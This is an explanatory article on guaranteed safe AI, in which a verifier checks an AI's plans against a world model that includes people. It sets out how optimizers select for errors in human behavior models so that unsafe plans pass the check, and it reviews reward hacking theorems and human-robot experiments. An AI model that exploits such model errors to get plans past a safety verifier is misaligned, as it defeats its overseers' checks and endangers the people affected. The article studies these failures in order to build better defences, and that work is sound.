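# Optimizers that exploit errors in models of human behavior, and planning over sets of models as a defense

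## Checking an AI's plans against a model that includes people

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals under which an AI system may act only on plans that carry a quantitative safety guarantee, such as a proof that the chance of injuring someone stays below a stated limit. People, often with help from AI, write a model of the part of the world the system will affect, and a separate program checks each plan against that model before the system carries it out. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) named and defined the family. It brings together several research agendas that its seventeen contributors, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, had published separately.

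The main argument for this approach is that testing has limits. A developer can run an AI system on a fixed set of test questions, or ask skilled people to provoke it into unsafe behavior (red-teaming). Either can reveal a fault, but a clean result is much weaker evidence, because nobody can try every situation. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in. This suggests a failure rate below one per million miles, but the estimate no longer holds if human drivers become more aggressive around such cars as they get used to them. Conclusions drawn from testing depend on unstated assumptions about how people will behave. A world model makes those assumptions explicit so that a regulator or a critic can dispute them, though they may still be false.

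### World model, specification, verifier

The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world. It must predict the consequences of any proposed output in enough detail for a safety rule to refer to them. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of getting such a model by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

| Level | What serves as the world model |
|--|--|
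| 0 | Nothing explicit; assumptions about the world sit in the training data and the code |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough weight to particular human-made models, such as those in the scientific literature |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models, possibly machine-generated, that human experts have audited in full |
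| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they simplify the laws of physics without ruling out anything those laws allow |
| 5 | Nothing; the safety specification must hold in every possible world |

Engineers already write models by hand for aircraft controllers, whose surroundings they know or control. According to the paper, it is doubtful that anyone can do this accurately for an AI that deals directly with human users or the world economy, and machine learning will probably supply the model there. One system can combine a very rigorous model of its sensors with a less rigorous model of its dealings with people. The description of people will therefore tend to be the least rigorous part of the overall model, though the other parts may be excellent.

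The safety specification is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable, often an upper limit on the probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues exclude open-ended goals from this specification. A plan must be able to satisfy it completely, after which further search can't improve the plan's safety score. This removes only part of the incentive to keep searching, because designers also specify what counts as success at the task (such as deliveries made or money saved), and the AI can still score higher on that measure by searching among the plans that meet the safety specification.

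The verifier checks or bounds whether a plan meets the specification in the world model. Verifiers are rated on their own scale from 0 to 10. The scale starts with no guarantee, moves through ad hoc tests and automated red-teaming, and reaches a sound upper bound on the probability of failure at Level 9. At Level 10, the proof is also short enough for humans to read. Strong guarantees need Level 8 or above. A bound is sound if the probability of failure in the world model cannot exceed it, but the probability in the real world may be higher. Even a valid Level 10 proof about a Level 1 model of people rests on premises that nobody can read.

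A safety proof can account for doubt about the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, we can be at least (1 − ε)ⁿ confident that a policy the verifier has proved safe over n steps is safe in the real world. With ε at 0.1% and a hundred steps, that is about 90%. The formula is only as useful as the value of ε, which someone also has to estimate for steps that involve human behavior.

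### From a proposed plan to a decision

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research, put £59 million into an attempt to build such a system. In the programme's founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) proposed a "gatekeeper": an AI that works out the real-world consequences of another AI agent's actions and keeps that agent within agreed limits. Early demonstrations might come from electricity-grid balancing, supply chains, clinical trials or mobile-phone networks. A longer list of possible uses included medical devices, epidemics, air traffic control and robots in human environments. ARIA's call for applicants, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), added bus dispatch, railway signals and triage in healthcare. ARIA has since turned the programme toward verification tools and cybersecurity, as Ammann described in *Safeguarded AI* in May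 2026.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call addressed to machine-learning teams, gives the clearest account of the intended workflow. Human experts write the world model and the specifications with AI assistants. A more advanced AI, which ARIA considers unsafe to deploy directly, works in a secure box and produces a solution to the task together with a certificate, meaning evidence that a simple checker can confirm. The verifier estimates or bounds the probability that the plan will violate the specification and rejects any plan for which that probability is above a threshold. When verification fails, control passes to a backup policy, which performs worse at the task but has a stronger guarantee across a wider range of situations. In symbols, the system accepts a plan π only if

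P_M(harm | π) ≤ limit,

where M is the world model. Everything to the left of the inequality sign is a statement about M.

The plan optimizer is any process that searches many possible plans or policies (rules for choosing an action in each situation) for one that scores best in a model. It can be the boxed AI, the training loop that produces a policy, or an ordinary planning algorithm. The published designs couple the optimizer closely to the verifier, although the optimizer nominally runs first and independently. Dalrymple wants AI systems to submit their outputs to the proof checker and iterate until they pass. The thesis also suggests "probabilistic shielding", which during training removes the actions that the verifier would reject, and a related method that adds the verifier's counterexamples to the training data. For automated planners, Dalrymple and colleagues see no need for a separate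 check, since the algorithm builds a plan to meet the specification from the start.

Formal verification as a whole has been moving the same way. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) reviews about 25 years of applications of a technique that computes the probability that a system in a mathematical model meets a formal requirement. Researchers first used the technique to check existing designs, and more recently to generate the controller from the requirement. This saves a great deal of effort, but it also gives the optimizer many attempts at the same model, with feedback on each.

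### Why people have to be in the model

The definition of guaranteed safe AI requires the world model to cover all future effects of the AI and its surroundings that are relevant to the specification. If harm depends on what a person does next, the model must cover that person's behavior too. An autonomous car's safety depends partly on what other drivers do. A grid controller has to match supply to demand, which changes when customers install solar panels or all stay home during a lockdown. With medical devices, the patient's habits matter as much as the machine. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a project that extracted typical behavior patterns of insulin-pump users from clinical data and found that switching from one pattern to another can significantly improve a patient's blood sugar control.

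Even so, it is easy to leave people out of a world model. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, the household robot example requires that no harm come to humans, but its world model lists home layouts, household tasks and constraints on the robot, with no model of humans. The medical adviser example models the human body and environmental factors, but not whether patients follow the advice. Only the self-driving example lists models of humans and their objectives. Dalrymple asked that early application areas rest on solid scientific understanding, so that the difficulty would lie in the number of moving parts. The list of areas included robots in human environments, although human behavior fits that description poorly.

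A human behavior model is the part of the world model that covers what people will do. It takes in the situation and the AI's action, and in the usual case it gives out a probability for each thing a person might do. It slots into a standard structure called a Markov decision process, which *Adaptive Human-Robot Collaborative Missions using Hybrid Task Planning* (2025) defines through a function from a state and an action to a probability distribution over next states. With people in the picture, that function splits in two:

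P(s′ | s, a) = Σₕ H(h | s, a) × W(s′ | s, a, h)

Here s is the present state, a is the AI's action, h is what the person does, and s′ is the next state. H is the human behavior model, and W covers everything else, such as how fast a vehicle brakes. An engineer can measure W on a test track. H is harder to measure, partly because it depends on a. People respond to what the AI does, so records of how they behaved under last year's plans may not describe how they will behave under a new one.

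Researchers build H in very different ways. Among the projects that Kwiatkowska and colleagues survey, one learned usage patterns from the logs of an app with thousands of users, another converted expert judgments into error rates for pharmacy staff, and a third built a model driver from ACT-R, a general computer model of human cognition. *Modeling and Simulation Based Engineering in the Context of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) gives a factory example in which a robot arm and a person assemble parts together, and it models the person as a script of gestures with random timing. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) surveys robot planners that treat people as a disturbance in the environment, an adversary, a collaborator, or an agent with uncertain behavior. These choices can lead to different verdicts on the same plan.

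Designers also revise the human model when a proof fails. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle, 2025) learns a coarse model of a driver from simulations and then computes whether any controller could guarantee safety against it. If none could, the designer may refine the driver model or change what the automation can do. Refinement is often legitimate, because a coarse model can allow behavior that no driver would show. But revising the driver model until a proof succeeds is also a kind of search, and it can end with a model that omits something drivers really do.

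Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behavior can be both highly accurate and open to human inspection, and remark that a model of that quality would itself amount to artificial general intelligence. To keep the model inspectable, they propose making it nondeterministic, so that it lists possible behaviors without assigning them probabilities. To the broader objection that the world is too complex to model, they reply that an AI is most dangerous when it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that where this is possible, sufficiently accurate models must be possible too. This reply is not enough in the case of people, because an AI might predict them well enough to carry out a plan while its overseers still have no model that they can audit.

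### A cart, a worker and a 1% limit

Consider a delivery cart in a warehouse that reaches an aisle just as a worker approaches the same spot. The plan optimizer compares two plans. Under "go" the cart crosses in front of the worker. Under "wait" it holds back until the worker has passed, which costs time and carries no risk. The specification limits the probability of harm to 1%. In the human behavior model the worker yields to a crossing cart with probability 0.995, and if the worker does not yield, the cart causes an injury (a simplification, since real carts brake). So

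P_M(harm | go) = 1 − 0.995 = 0.005,

or 0.5%, half of what the specification allows. The verifier accepts "go", and the optimizer prefers it because it is faster.

The figure 0.995 is a single-model probability, meaning that one model assigns one number to each event and the verifier treats that number as correct. Designers who doubt the model can take a weighted average over several models, but the result is still one number. Suppose they put 90% of their confidence in the original model and 10% in a rival model in which the worker yields only 97% of the time. The chance of harm is then 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 3% = 0.75%, and "go" still passes. With equal confidence in both models, it is 1.75%, and "go" fails. The result depends on the weights, which the designers have to supply.

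Knightian uncertainty is uncertainty to which one assigns no single probability. It is named after the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished measurable risk from uncertainty that nobody can quantify. Designers who treat their uncertainty about the worker this way keep both 0.995 and 0.97 as possibilities and give them no weights. The two resulting figures for harm, 0.5% and 3%, fall on opposite sides of the limit, so the designers need a further rule to decide. Dalrymple wanted modeling languages that could express both kinds of uncertainty, because some spaces of possibilities come with no probabilities, nor even an obvious way to count every case as equally likely. The definition of guaranteed safe AI allows this, since the guarantee may rest on one world model, a distribution over several, or a set of them.

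"Go" should pass only if the real worker yields at least 99% of the time, so an overestimate of slightly more than half a percentage point is enough to let a bad plan through. Errors of that size are easy to make. The 0.995 might rest on 1,000 recorded crossings in which the worker failed to yield five times, and a standard 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would then run from about 0.16% to 1.16%, which extends past the 1% limit. Or the recordings might date from months when people drove the carts at walking pace. In either case, the verifier correctly computes the 0.5% that the model implies, even if the worker in the real aisle yields only 97% of the time. A pass therefore doesn't show whether "go" is safe or 0.995 is wrong.

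## How searching over plans selects for errors in the model

The warehouse cart had two plans to choose from. A real optimizer may use the same model to score thousands or millions of plans and keep the highest-scoring one. The more plans it compares, the more the model tends to understate the harm of the plan it chooses.

### Choosing the lowest of many estimates

Suppose the optimizer compares N plans, and write the harm that the model gives for plan i as

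mᵢ = tᵢ + eᵢ,

where tᵢ is the plan's true probability of harm and eᵢ is the model's error. A negative error makes the plan look safer than it is. Assume that the errors are random and average zero, so that the model favors no plan in advance.

The optimizer selects the plan with the lowest modeled harm. Call this plan s, and call the plan with the lowest true harm b. The optimizer preferred s, so m_s can't be higher than m_b. And b is truly the safest, so t_b can't be higher than t_s. On average, then,

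E[m_s] ≤ E[m_b] = t_b ≤ E[t_s],

where E means the average over all the ways the errors could have fallen. The average error of the selected plan, E[m_s] − E[t_s], is therefore zero or negative. It is zero only if the optimizer would pick a truly safest plan whatever the errors were. In every other case the selected plan is on average more harmful than the model indicates, even though the model errs equally in both directions across the plans as a whole.

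*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave the effect its name. The paper is about business decisions in which managers pick the project with the highest estimated value, then find that it is worth less than estimated. In its simplest illustration, three projects are each truly worth zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. With 10 projects it would average 1.54, with 100 about 2.5, and with a million about 4.9.

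The effect is smaller when the options' true values differ, because the option with the highest estimate is then more likely to be the best one. Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction to their paper that recalculated the three-project case after a consultant found a mistake in their simulation. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 (the original paper reported 0.22). When they are three standard deviations apart, it is 0.07.

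The same thing happens in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) collects some figures. In a 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids added up to $900 million and the second-highest bids to only $370 million. In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the average winning bid was $10.01. Groups of six or seven bidders lost money, while groups of three or four made some profit.

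An investor who relies on an over-optimistic estimate may still have picked the best project available. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which deals with experiments that pick the best of several treatments, separates the gap between the winner's estimate and its own true value from the gap between that estimate and the value of the truly best treatment. Whether a selected plan meets a safety limit depends on the plan's own true value, so a plan that causes harm 3% of the time breaks a 1% limit even if every other plan was worse.

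### The same search with a pass mark

Guaranteed safe AI compares each plan with a fixed limit as well as with other plans, but selection still biases the result. Marks (2013) pointed out in *The Satisficer's Curse* that people who accept an uncertain prospect because its estimate clears a threshold overvalue it on average, even if they never look for the best one.

Take a deliberately bleak case. Every plan truly has a 10% chance of causing harm, and the limit is 1%. The error is normal on a logarithmic scale: log₁₀ of the modeled harm equals log₁₀ of the true harm plus an error with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5. The model is thus typically off by a factor of about three in one direction or the other. A plan passes wrongly if the model understates its harm at least tenfold, which takes an error of −1, or two standard deviations. That happens 2.3% of the time. If the errors of different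 plans are independent, the chance that at least one of N plans passes is

1 − (1 − 0.0228)ᴺ.

| Plans compared | Chance that at least one unsafe plan passes |
|--|--|
| 1 | 2.3% |
| 10 | 21% |
| 30 | 50% |
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% |

On average, this model overestimates harm. Its estimates (capped at 100%) average about 18%, compared with the true 10%, because tripling an estimate raises it by more than dividing it by three lowers it. An auditor who checked the model on randomly chosen plans would find it somewhat too cautious.

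Dalrymple and colleagues warned that a measure of harm that works in normal situations may stop matching real harm once it becomes a target. They require that a plan be able to satisfy the specification completely, but this doesn't help in the bleak case. There, an AI that submits plans until one passes will need 44 attempts on average, and the plan that passes is unsafe. A limit reduces the pressure to optimize only if the search can easily find safe plans.

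Suppose instead that 1% of plans are truly safe, with a harm of 0.1%, and the other 99% still have a harm of 10%. Nearly all the safe plans pass, and so do 2.3% of the unsafe ones. But there are so many unsafe plans that they make up about 70% of everything that passes. If half of all plans were safe, unsafe plans would make up only about 2%. Where risky plans are also faster, as in the warehouse, an optimizer that prefers speed is even more likely to choose an unsafe plan from those that pass.

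Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with prior knowledge about the options, using Bayes' rule. Suppose that the true harm of plans also varies around 10%, with the same spread as the errors. If the model gives a harm of 1%, the corrected estimate is halfway between 1% and 10% on a logarithmic scale, or about 3%. The model would have to give 0.1% for the corrected estimate to be 1%. If the assumed spreads are right, the correction works however many plans the optimizer compares. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems for AI agents that are part of the world they model, therefore calls this the easiest form of the problem to beat. But the designers have to know how large the errors are, including for kinds of plans that nobody has tried.

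### From noise to directed search

So far, the errors have been scattered at random over the plans, and the optimizer has only chosen among existing plans. Many optimizers also change a plan slightly, check whether the score improves, and if it does, keep going in that direction.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguished several ways in which optimizing a measure breaks its link to the goal. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Regressional Goodhart comes from selecting on noise, and it occurs with any imperfect measure. In extremal Goodhart, selection moves into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. This can happen because someone fitted too simple a formula to a narrow range of data, or because the world works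 differently outside that range. One of their examples is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for.

The cart can illustrate a formula that is too simple. Let x be its speed above walking pace, in arbitrary units. A faster cart spends less time in the aisle, which lowers the risk, but at high speed workers can no longer get out of the way. Suppose the true harm, in percent, is 5 − x + 0.1x³, and that all the recorded crossings lie between x = 0 and x = 1. The last term never exceeds 0.1 percentage points in that range, so an engineer might reasonably leave it out and use 5 − x. An optimizer using that formula raises the speed to x = 4.5, where the modeled harm is 0.5% and the plan passes. The true harm is about 9.6%. No speed meets the 1% limit, since the lowest true harm is about 3.8%, near x = 1.8. Random selection among plans in the recorded speed range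 would never have produced a false pass, because the modeled harm there is at least 4%.

Directed search also collects small random errors far more efficiently than picking whole plans at random. Suppose a plan consists of 100 separate choices, each between two equally good options, and the model's errors add up across choices. By comparing the two options for each choice, the optimizer makes at most 200 comparisons of modeled harm and reaches a total error more than five standard deviations in its favor, measured against the spread among ordinary plans. Someone drawing whole plans at random would need roughly 100 million draws to expect one that extreme. The number of plans a program has scored can therefore badly understate how hard it has searched.

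The forum post *Optimization happens inside the mind, not in the world* gives an example from chess. When two strong programs play each other, both sometimes estimate that they are slightly ahead. Each steers toward positions that it rates highly, so the game moves toward positions where their evaluations disagree, even if the programs agree about most positions.

Manheim and Garrabrant's other two categories involve the effects of acting. In causal Goodhart, the intervention itself changes the relationship. For example, someone might build so many windmills that the windmills change the wind the plans depended on. People also respond to plans, so the model's errors about them depend on which plan the AI carries out. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with its own aims works against the measure. Model exploitation can happen without such an agent, since the program that sped up the cart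 was only following a line downward.

### What makes the effect larger or smaller

If the errors are normally distributed, the most favorable error grows slowly with the number of plans. Going from 100 plans to a million increases its expected size only from about 2.5 to 4.9 standard deviations. It grows much faster if very large errors are less rare. When the chance of an error larger than x falls off like 1/x³, the same increase in the number of plans makes the largest error about 20 times larger.

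*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes how heavy-tailed errors affect the goal when the measure equals the goal plus an error. If the errors are normally distributed, raising the measure still tends to advance the goal, but by less than the measure rises. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. Choosing the highest-scoring option is then worse than choosing a merely good one. A model of human behavior could have such errors if it is nearly right in most situations and completely wrong in a few.

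Searching over more plans makes it more likely that an error specific to one plan lets an unsafe plan pass, but it doesn't have this effect for errors that all plans share. In the earlier example, where the errors are independent, at least one of the 100 unsafe plans passes 90% of the time. If half the variance of the error is common to all the plans, that chance falls to about 38%. If the whole error is common, the chance stays at 2.3% however many plans the optimizer searches, but when the error does occur, all 100 plans pass together, so choosing a different one doesn't help.

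Errors that correlate with the kind of plan are worse for safety than random errors. *Decision System Engineering* notes that when options have different biases, selection rewards favorable bias as well as good luck. If the model consistently understates the harm of plans that hurry people, the optimizer will keep finding such plans. More computing time or more simulated crossings won't fix this, because the error is in the model and doesn't average out.

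### Theorems about imperfect proxies and models

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines whether an imperfect measure can ever be completely safe to optimize. It studies reward functions, which assign a score to each thing an agent does, and calls a proxy and the true reward hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite order. In one example, a person values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. If the robot's reward covers only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the person would prefer the reverse. A reward that covers the attic and bedroom but not the kitchen never produces such a reversal.

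That proxy is harmless only because the robot has few plans to choose from. Skalse and colleagues proved that when an agent can choose its actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two is constant and so gives every policy the same value.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) extends the result from rewards to world models, where the goal is fixed and the predictions are wrong. Two models are exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite order. The old proof doesn't carry over, because a policy's value depends on the transition probabilities in a more complicated way than on the rewards. The new proof is based on how each model's score changes when a policy changes slightly. Unless the two scores always rise in the same direction, some small change raises the score in the model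 and lowers it in reality. So where policies can vary continuously, every model that doesn't rank them exactly as reality does reverses at least one pair, unless all policies score equally in the model or in reality. Restricting the search to nearly optimal policies doesn't remove the reversals. A finite set of policies guarantees a simplification that reverses no pair for rewards, but not for world models.

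These theorems establish that a bad reversal exists, but not that an optimizer will find it or that it will matter. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition from Laidlaw and colleagues, which counts a proxy as hackable only if the policy that is best for the proxy earns less true reward than some reference policy. For a gatekeeper, the natural reference would be the backup policy. A model can also pass plans that exceed a safety limit without reversing any rankings. If it reports half the true harm for every plan, it ranks them all correctly but still passes plans with 2% harm under a 1% limit. But reversals among plans far below the limit do no damage.

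*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines how bad the outcome gets. In its setting, a person cares about several attributes of the world, limited resources force trade-offs among them, and the AI's objective includes only some. If the optimization converges, it drives every omitted attribute to its lowest possible value, because the AI can always give up a little of that attribute to gain more of one in the objective. The paper's example is a recommender system that optimizes ad revenue and engagement quality while ignoring content diversity and community well-being. Total value rises at first and then falls, whichever pair of attributes is chosen as the objective. The paper also proves that, under a certain technical condition, the loss can be arbitrarily large if some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

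Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, objects that this last condition doesn't pick out the right cases. Suppose happiness and beauty both start at 2 and the AI maximizes only happiness. Beauty falls to 0 and happiness rises to about 4.25, so the total rises slightly, from 4 to about 4.25. If both had started at 3, the total would have fallen from 6 to about 4.25. The condition also excludes every case where there is a limit to how bad things can get, although optimizing a proxy can do harm there too. Whether a search does damage therefore depends on the starting point and on how much there is to lose, and we can't infer either from the fact that the objective is incomplete.

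### What (1 − ε)ⁿ requires

Dalrymple and colleagues' bound of (1 − ε)ⁿ, where ε limits the chance that the model is wrong at each step, appears to account for model error directly. If the model has at least a 1 − ε chance of being right at each step, given that it was right at all earlier steps, then multiplying these chances gives at least a (1 − ε)ⁿ chance that it is right at all n steps. The proof applies as long as the model stays right.

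The bound weakens quickly over long tasks. For n = 1,000 steps, an ε of 0.001 gives a lower limit of only 37% on the chance of avoiding harm, and raising that limit to 99% requires an ε of about 0.00001. The actual chance may be higher, because a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm, and if its errors cluster, long error-free stretches are more likely than the formula implies. But the proof may also allow some harm. If it only shows that the probability of harm in the model is at most 1%, the bound on total risk must add that 1% to the risk from model error.

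The more serious difficulty is that ε, the model's error rate, depends on the plan, because the plan helps determine which situations come up. Suppose the optimizer chooses among 1,000 plans. The model is perfect for 999 of them, and for the remaining plan it is wrong 1% of the time at each step. Averaged over the plans, ε is 0.00001, and over 1,000 steps the formula gives 99%. For the one plan with errors, it gives 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. If the model's errors make that plan look best, the optimizer will choose it, and the 99% figure won't apply to the plan that is carried out.

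The bound protects people only if ε holds under the plan the optimizer selects. Designers can either prove that the same ε holds for every plan the optimizer could choose, or measure it again for the selected plan. The model's error rate on last year's records can be used only if the new plan leads to the same situations and the same responses.

### The simulation lemma

Reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns a policy by trial and error, has a well-known result about the same problem. Researchers often train a policy inside a learned model and want to know how it will do in reality. The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh published in 2002, limits the difference. Let δ be the largest gap, in any situation and for any action, between the probabilities that the model and reality give to the same event one step later. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and a discount factor γ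 makes later rewards count for less, so that the policy effectively looks 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. If the rewards themselves are known, then

|value in the model − value in reality| ≤ γδ / (1 − γ)².

With an effective horizon of 100 steps and a δ of 1%, the right-hand side is 99. The largest possible value is 100, so the lemma excludes almost nothing. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that the usual proof counts errors more than once, so the probability it treats as misplaced can add up to more than 100%. The paper instead proves that the predicted and real distributions still overlap by at least (1 − δ)ᵗ after t steps. This is the same expression as in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, with δ in place of ε. In the example, it lowers the limit from 99 to about 50, and no general bound based on δ alone can be tighter.

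δ covers every situation and every policy, unlike an average error rate, so the lemma applies to whichever policy the optimizer selects. Lobel and Parr add that the best policy in the model falls short of the truly best policy by at most twice the limit, however hard the optimizer searches. In the single-step cart example, the modeled chance of yielding was 0.995 and the true chance was 0.97, so δ is 0.025. The true harm can therefore be at most 0.5% + 2.5% = 3%, which is its actual value. A verifier that added δ to the modeled harm would have rejected "go".

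*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) points out that the worst-case error δ, taken over every state and action, is hard to achieve or check. The survey gives a second version of the lemma that starts from the average error on recorded data, which engineers can estimate. This version adds a term for how far the new policy departs from the one that produced the data. The term grows so fast that, at a horizon of 100 steps, it exceeds the largest possible value once the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies (a measure of how different two distributions are) is above roughly 0.00001. Past that point the guarantee is vacuous, and the data no longer support a conclusion about whether the policy performs well or badly.

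*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses the tighter lemma to ask how far ahead one can plan before a serious reversal becomes possible. A serious reversal means that the model prefers one policy by more than some margin g while reality prefers the other by more than g. None can occur if the effective horizon is no longer than

H = [(1 + g) + √((1 − g)² + 4g/δ)] / 2.

If g equals one step's maximum reward and δ is 0.1%, the horizon H is about 33 steps. Making the model a hundred times more accurate extends H to about 317 steps, so even large improvements in accuracy increase the horizon fairly modestly.

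### When exploitation should not be expected

If the model's error is smaller than the safety margin for every plan the optimizer can reach, no search can find an unsafe plan that passes the safety check. The same holds if the model errs only toward caution, because plans are then at least as safe as the model predicts. Planning against the worst model in a set is meant to ensure this caution, and it does if the set contains the true model.

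Exploitation is also unlikely when people choose among a few familiar plans. If the choice is among three delivery routes that workers have used for years, the optimizer has little to select from, and the records cover the situations that will arise. The risk is also lower when the true differences between plans are much larger than the errors. In Smith and Winkler's example, when the options lie three standard deviations apart, the best one is chosen 98% of the time. A very short horizon also helps, because errors have less time to build up.

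An independent check can restore some of the safety lost in the search. In the bleak case, suppose a second model, whose errors are independent of the first model's, checks the one plan chosen from 100. It will wrongly pass that plan only 2.3% of the time, so the chance of an unsafe plan passing both models is about 2%, down from 90% with the first model alone. This works only if the optimizer can't keep trying. If it learns the result and can submit another plan, it is now searching for errors in both models. The errors must also be independent, and they probably wouldn't be if both models of the workers were built from the same records of carts moving at walking pace.

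## Why models of people fail under optimization, and what experiments show

In experiments, models of human behavior err in consistent directions as well as at random, and the consistent errors are more serious. Designers could often have foreseen the causes. They may assume that people are more rational, attentive or cooperative than they really are. The data may include few examples of the situations that a new plan creates. People may also behave differently once the AI starts to act.

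### Assuming that people will do the sensible thing

The simplest assumption about people is that they choose the best available action. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two small games to show when this assumption does harm. In a competitive game, an AI that assumes its opponent will play perfectly picks a branch where it expects 3 points, and gets 7 when the opponent blunders. In a cooperative game with shared points, an AI that assumes its partner will play perfectly picks a branch where it expects 8, and gets 1, the worst possible outcome, when the partner blunders. So training by self-play, which produced programs that could beat human experts at Go, may produce poor teammates.

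The researchers tested this in a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. Players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and serve it for 20 points. For each of five kitchens, they recorded about 16 games between pairs of people, split the recordings in half and trained a separate model on each half to imitate the players. They used one model to train agents and kept the other as a stand-in for real people.

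Agents trained only with copies of themselves scored very well together but far worse with the stand-in. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only the top pot and waited there for soup while their partner filled the bottom one. Agents that learned by trial and error with the first human model did much better with the stand-in, though not as well as agents trained with the stand-in itself.

A conventional planning algorithm was more brittle. It performed well with an exact model of its partner, but when it planned with one human model and played with the other, the pair often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and scored little or nothing. This happened even though both models imitated players from the same pool, in the same kitchen and by the same method. The researchers made the problem worse by having both models always take their most likely action, which kept the computation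 manageable but meant that no random move could break a loop.

Carroll and colleagues then paired their learned agents with 60 people recruited online. Agents trained on the human model outscored the self-trained agents in three kitchens and roughly matched the best of them in the other two. The overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in simulation. In two kitchens where players need a joint strategy, the imitation model was very poor, and the agents that relied on it did worse.

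A planner can go wrong even with a model that gives the right probabilities, if it plans as if it controlled other people's choices. *Contingencies from Observations* (Rhinehart, He et al., 2021) studied a simulated car trying to turn left across oncoming traffic, where the oncoming driver may or may not yield. The researchers trained one model to forecast how both cars would move and gave it to two planners. The first searched for the best combination of its own path and the other driver's path. The second searched for a policy, including a way to back out, that would do well on average over what the other driver might do.

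Made-up numbers show why this matters. Suppose the other driver yields 60% of the time, a quick turn is worth 10 if the driver yields and −100 if not, and waiting is worth 0. The first planner adds the logarithm of the driver's probability to the value of the outcome, as a penalty for unlikely behavior. For "turn, and the driver yields" this gives

10 + ln 0.6 ≈ 9.5,

which beats waiting. The average over both possibilities is

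0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−100) = −34.

The penalty for counting on the other driver is tiny, because yielding is quite likely.

Rhinehart and colleagues ran each planner 30 times on left turns, on overtaking and on right turns into an occupied lane. They also tried a third planner, which committed to one fixed path and ignored its own influence on the other driver. In each cell of the table, the first number is how many times the car reached its goal, and the second is how many times it did so as fast as an expert and without a near-collision.

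| Planner | Left turns | Overtaking | Right turns |
|--|--|--|--|
| Chooses both cars' paths | 30 / 9 | 29 / 12 | 23 / 9 |
| Fixed path, ignores its own influence | 30 / 0 | 30 / 0 | 30 / 0 |
| Adapts to what the other driver does | 29 / 28 | 27 / 27 | 27 / 27 |

The planner that chose both paths had a near-collision every time the other driver failed to yield. Judged only by whether the car arrived, it was perfect at left turns. The planner with a fixed path always waited, even for drivers who would have let it go. The "human" drivers and the training data both came from scripts, so the experiment compares ways of using a model and doesn't show how real drivers respond. A verifier that computes the total probability of harm averages over what people might do, so it would catch the first planner's mistake if the probabilities it used were right.

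Wrong assumptions don't always produce bad plans. In *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human–robot interaction), Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) simulated a robot car with two slow trucks ahead of it. To do well, it had to merge in front of a human driver in the next lane, who would have to make room. The robot predicted the driver's behavior using a theory of mind, meaning a model in which the driver weighs goals such as making progress and avoiding collisions, then picks the best plan. The researchers changed the simulated driver in one way at a time, each change making a particular assumption of the model false.

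Some changes affected drivers' attention and planning. One driver couldn't see cars in its blind spot, and another planned one step ahead instead of five. Other changes affected goals and abilities, such as disliking having cars in the blind spot or being less able to brake and turn. The last driver was aggressive and tried to stay in front of the robot.

The robot with the theory of mind still earned at least as much reward as one with a neural network trained on the changed driver's behavior. It wrongly predicted that the aggressive driver would slow down, so it merged. Because the robot could plan only a few steps ahead, a correct prediction would have led it to hold back, which earned less over the whole drive. The wrong prediction and the short planning horizon happened to cancel out, but Swamy and colleagues warn that in another setting their effects could add up. The high reward also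 isn't evidence of safety, since the robot cut in front of a driver it wrongly expected to slow down.

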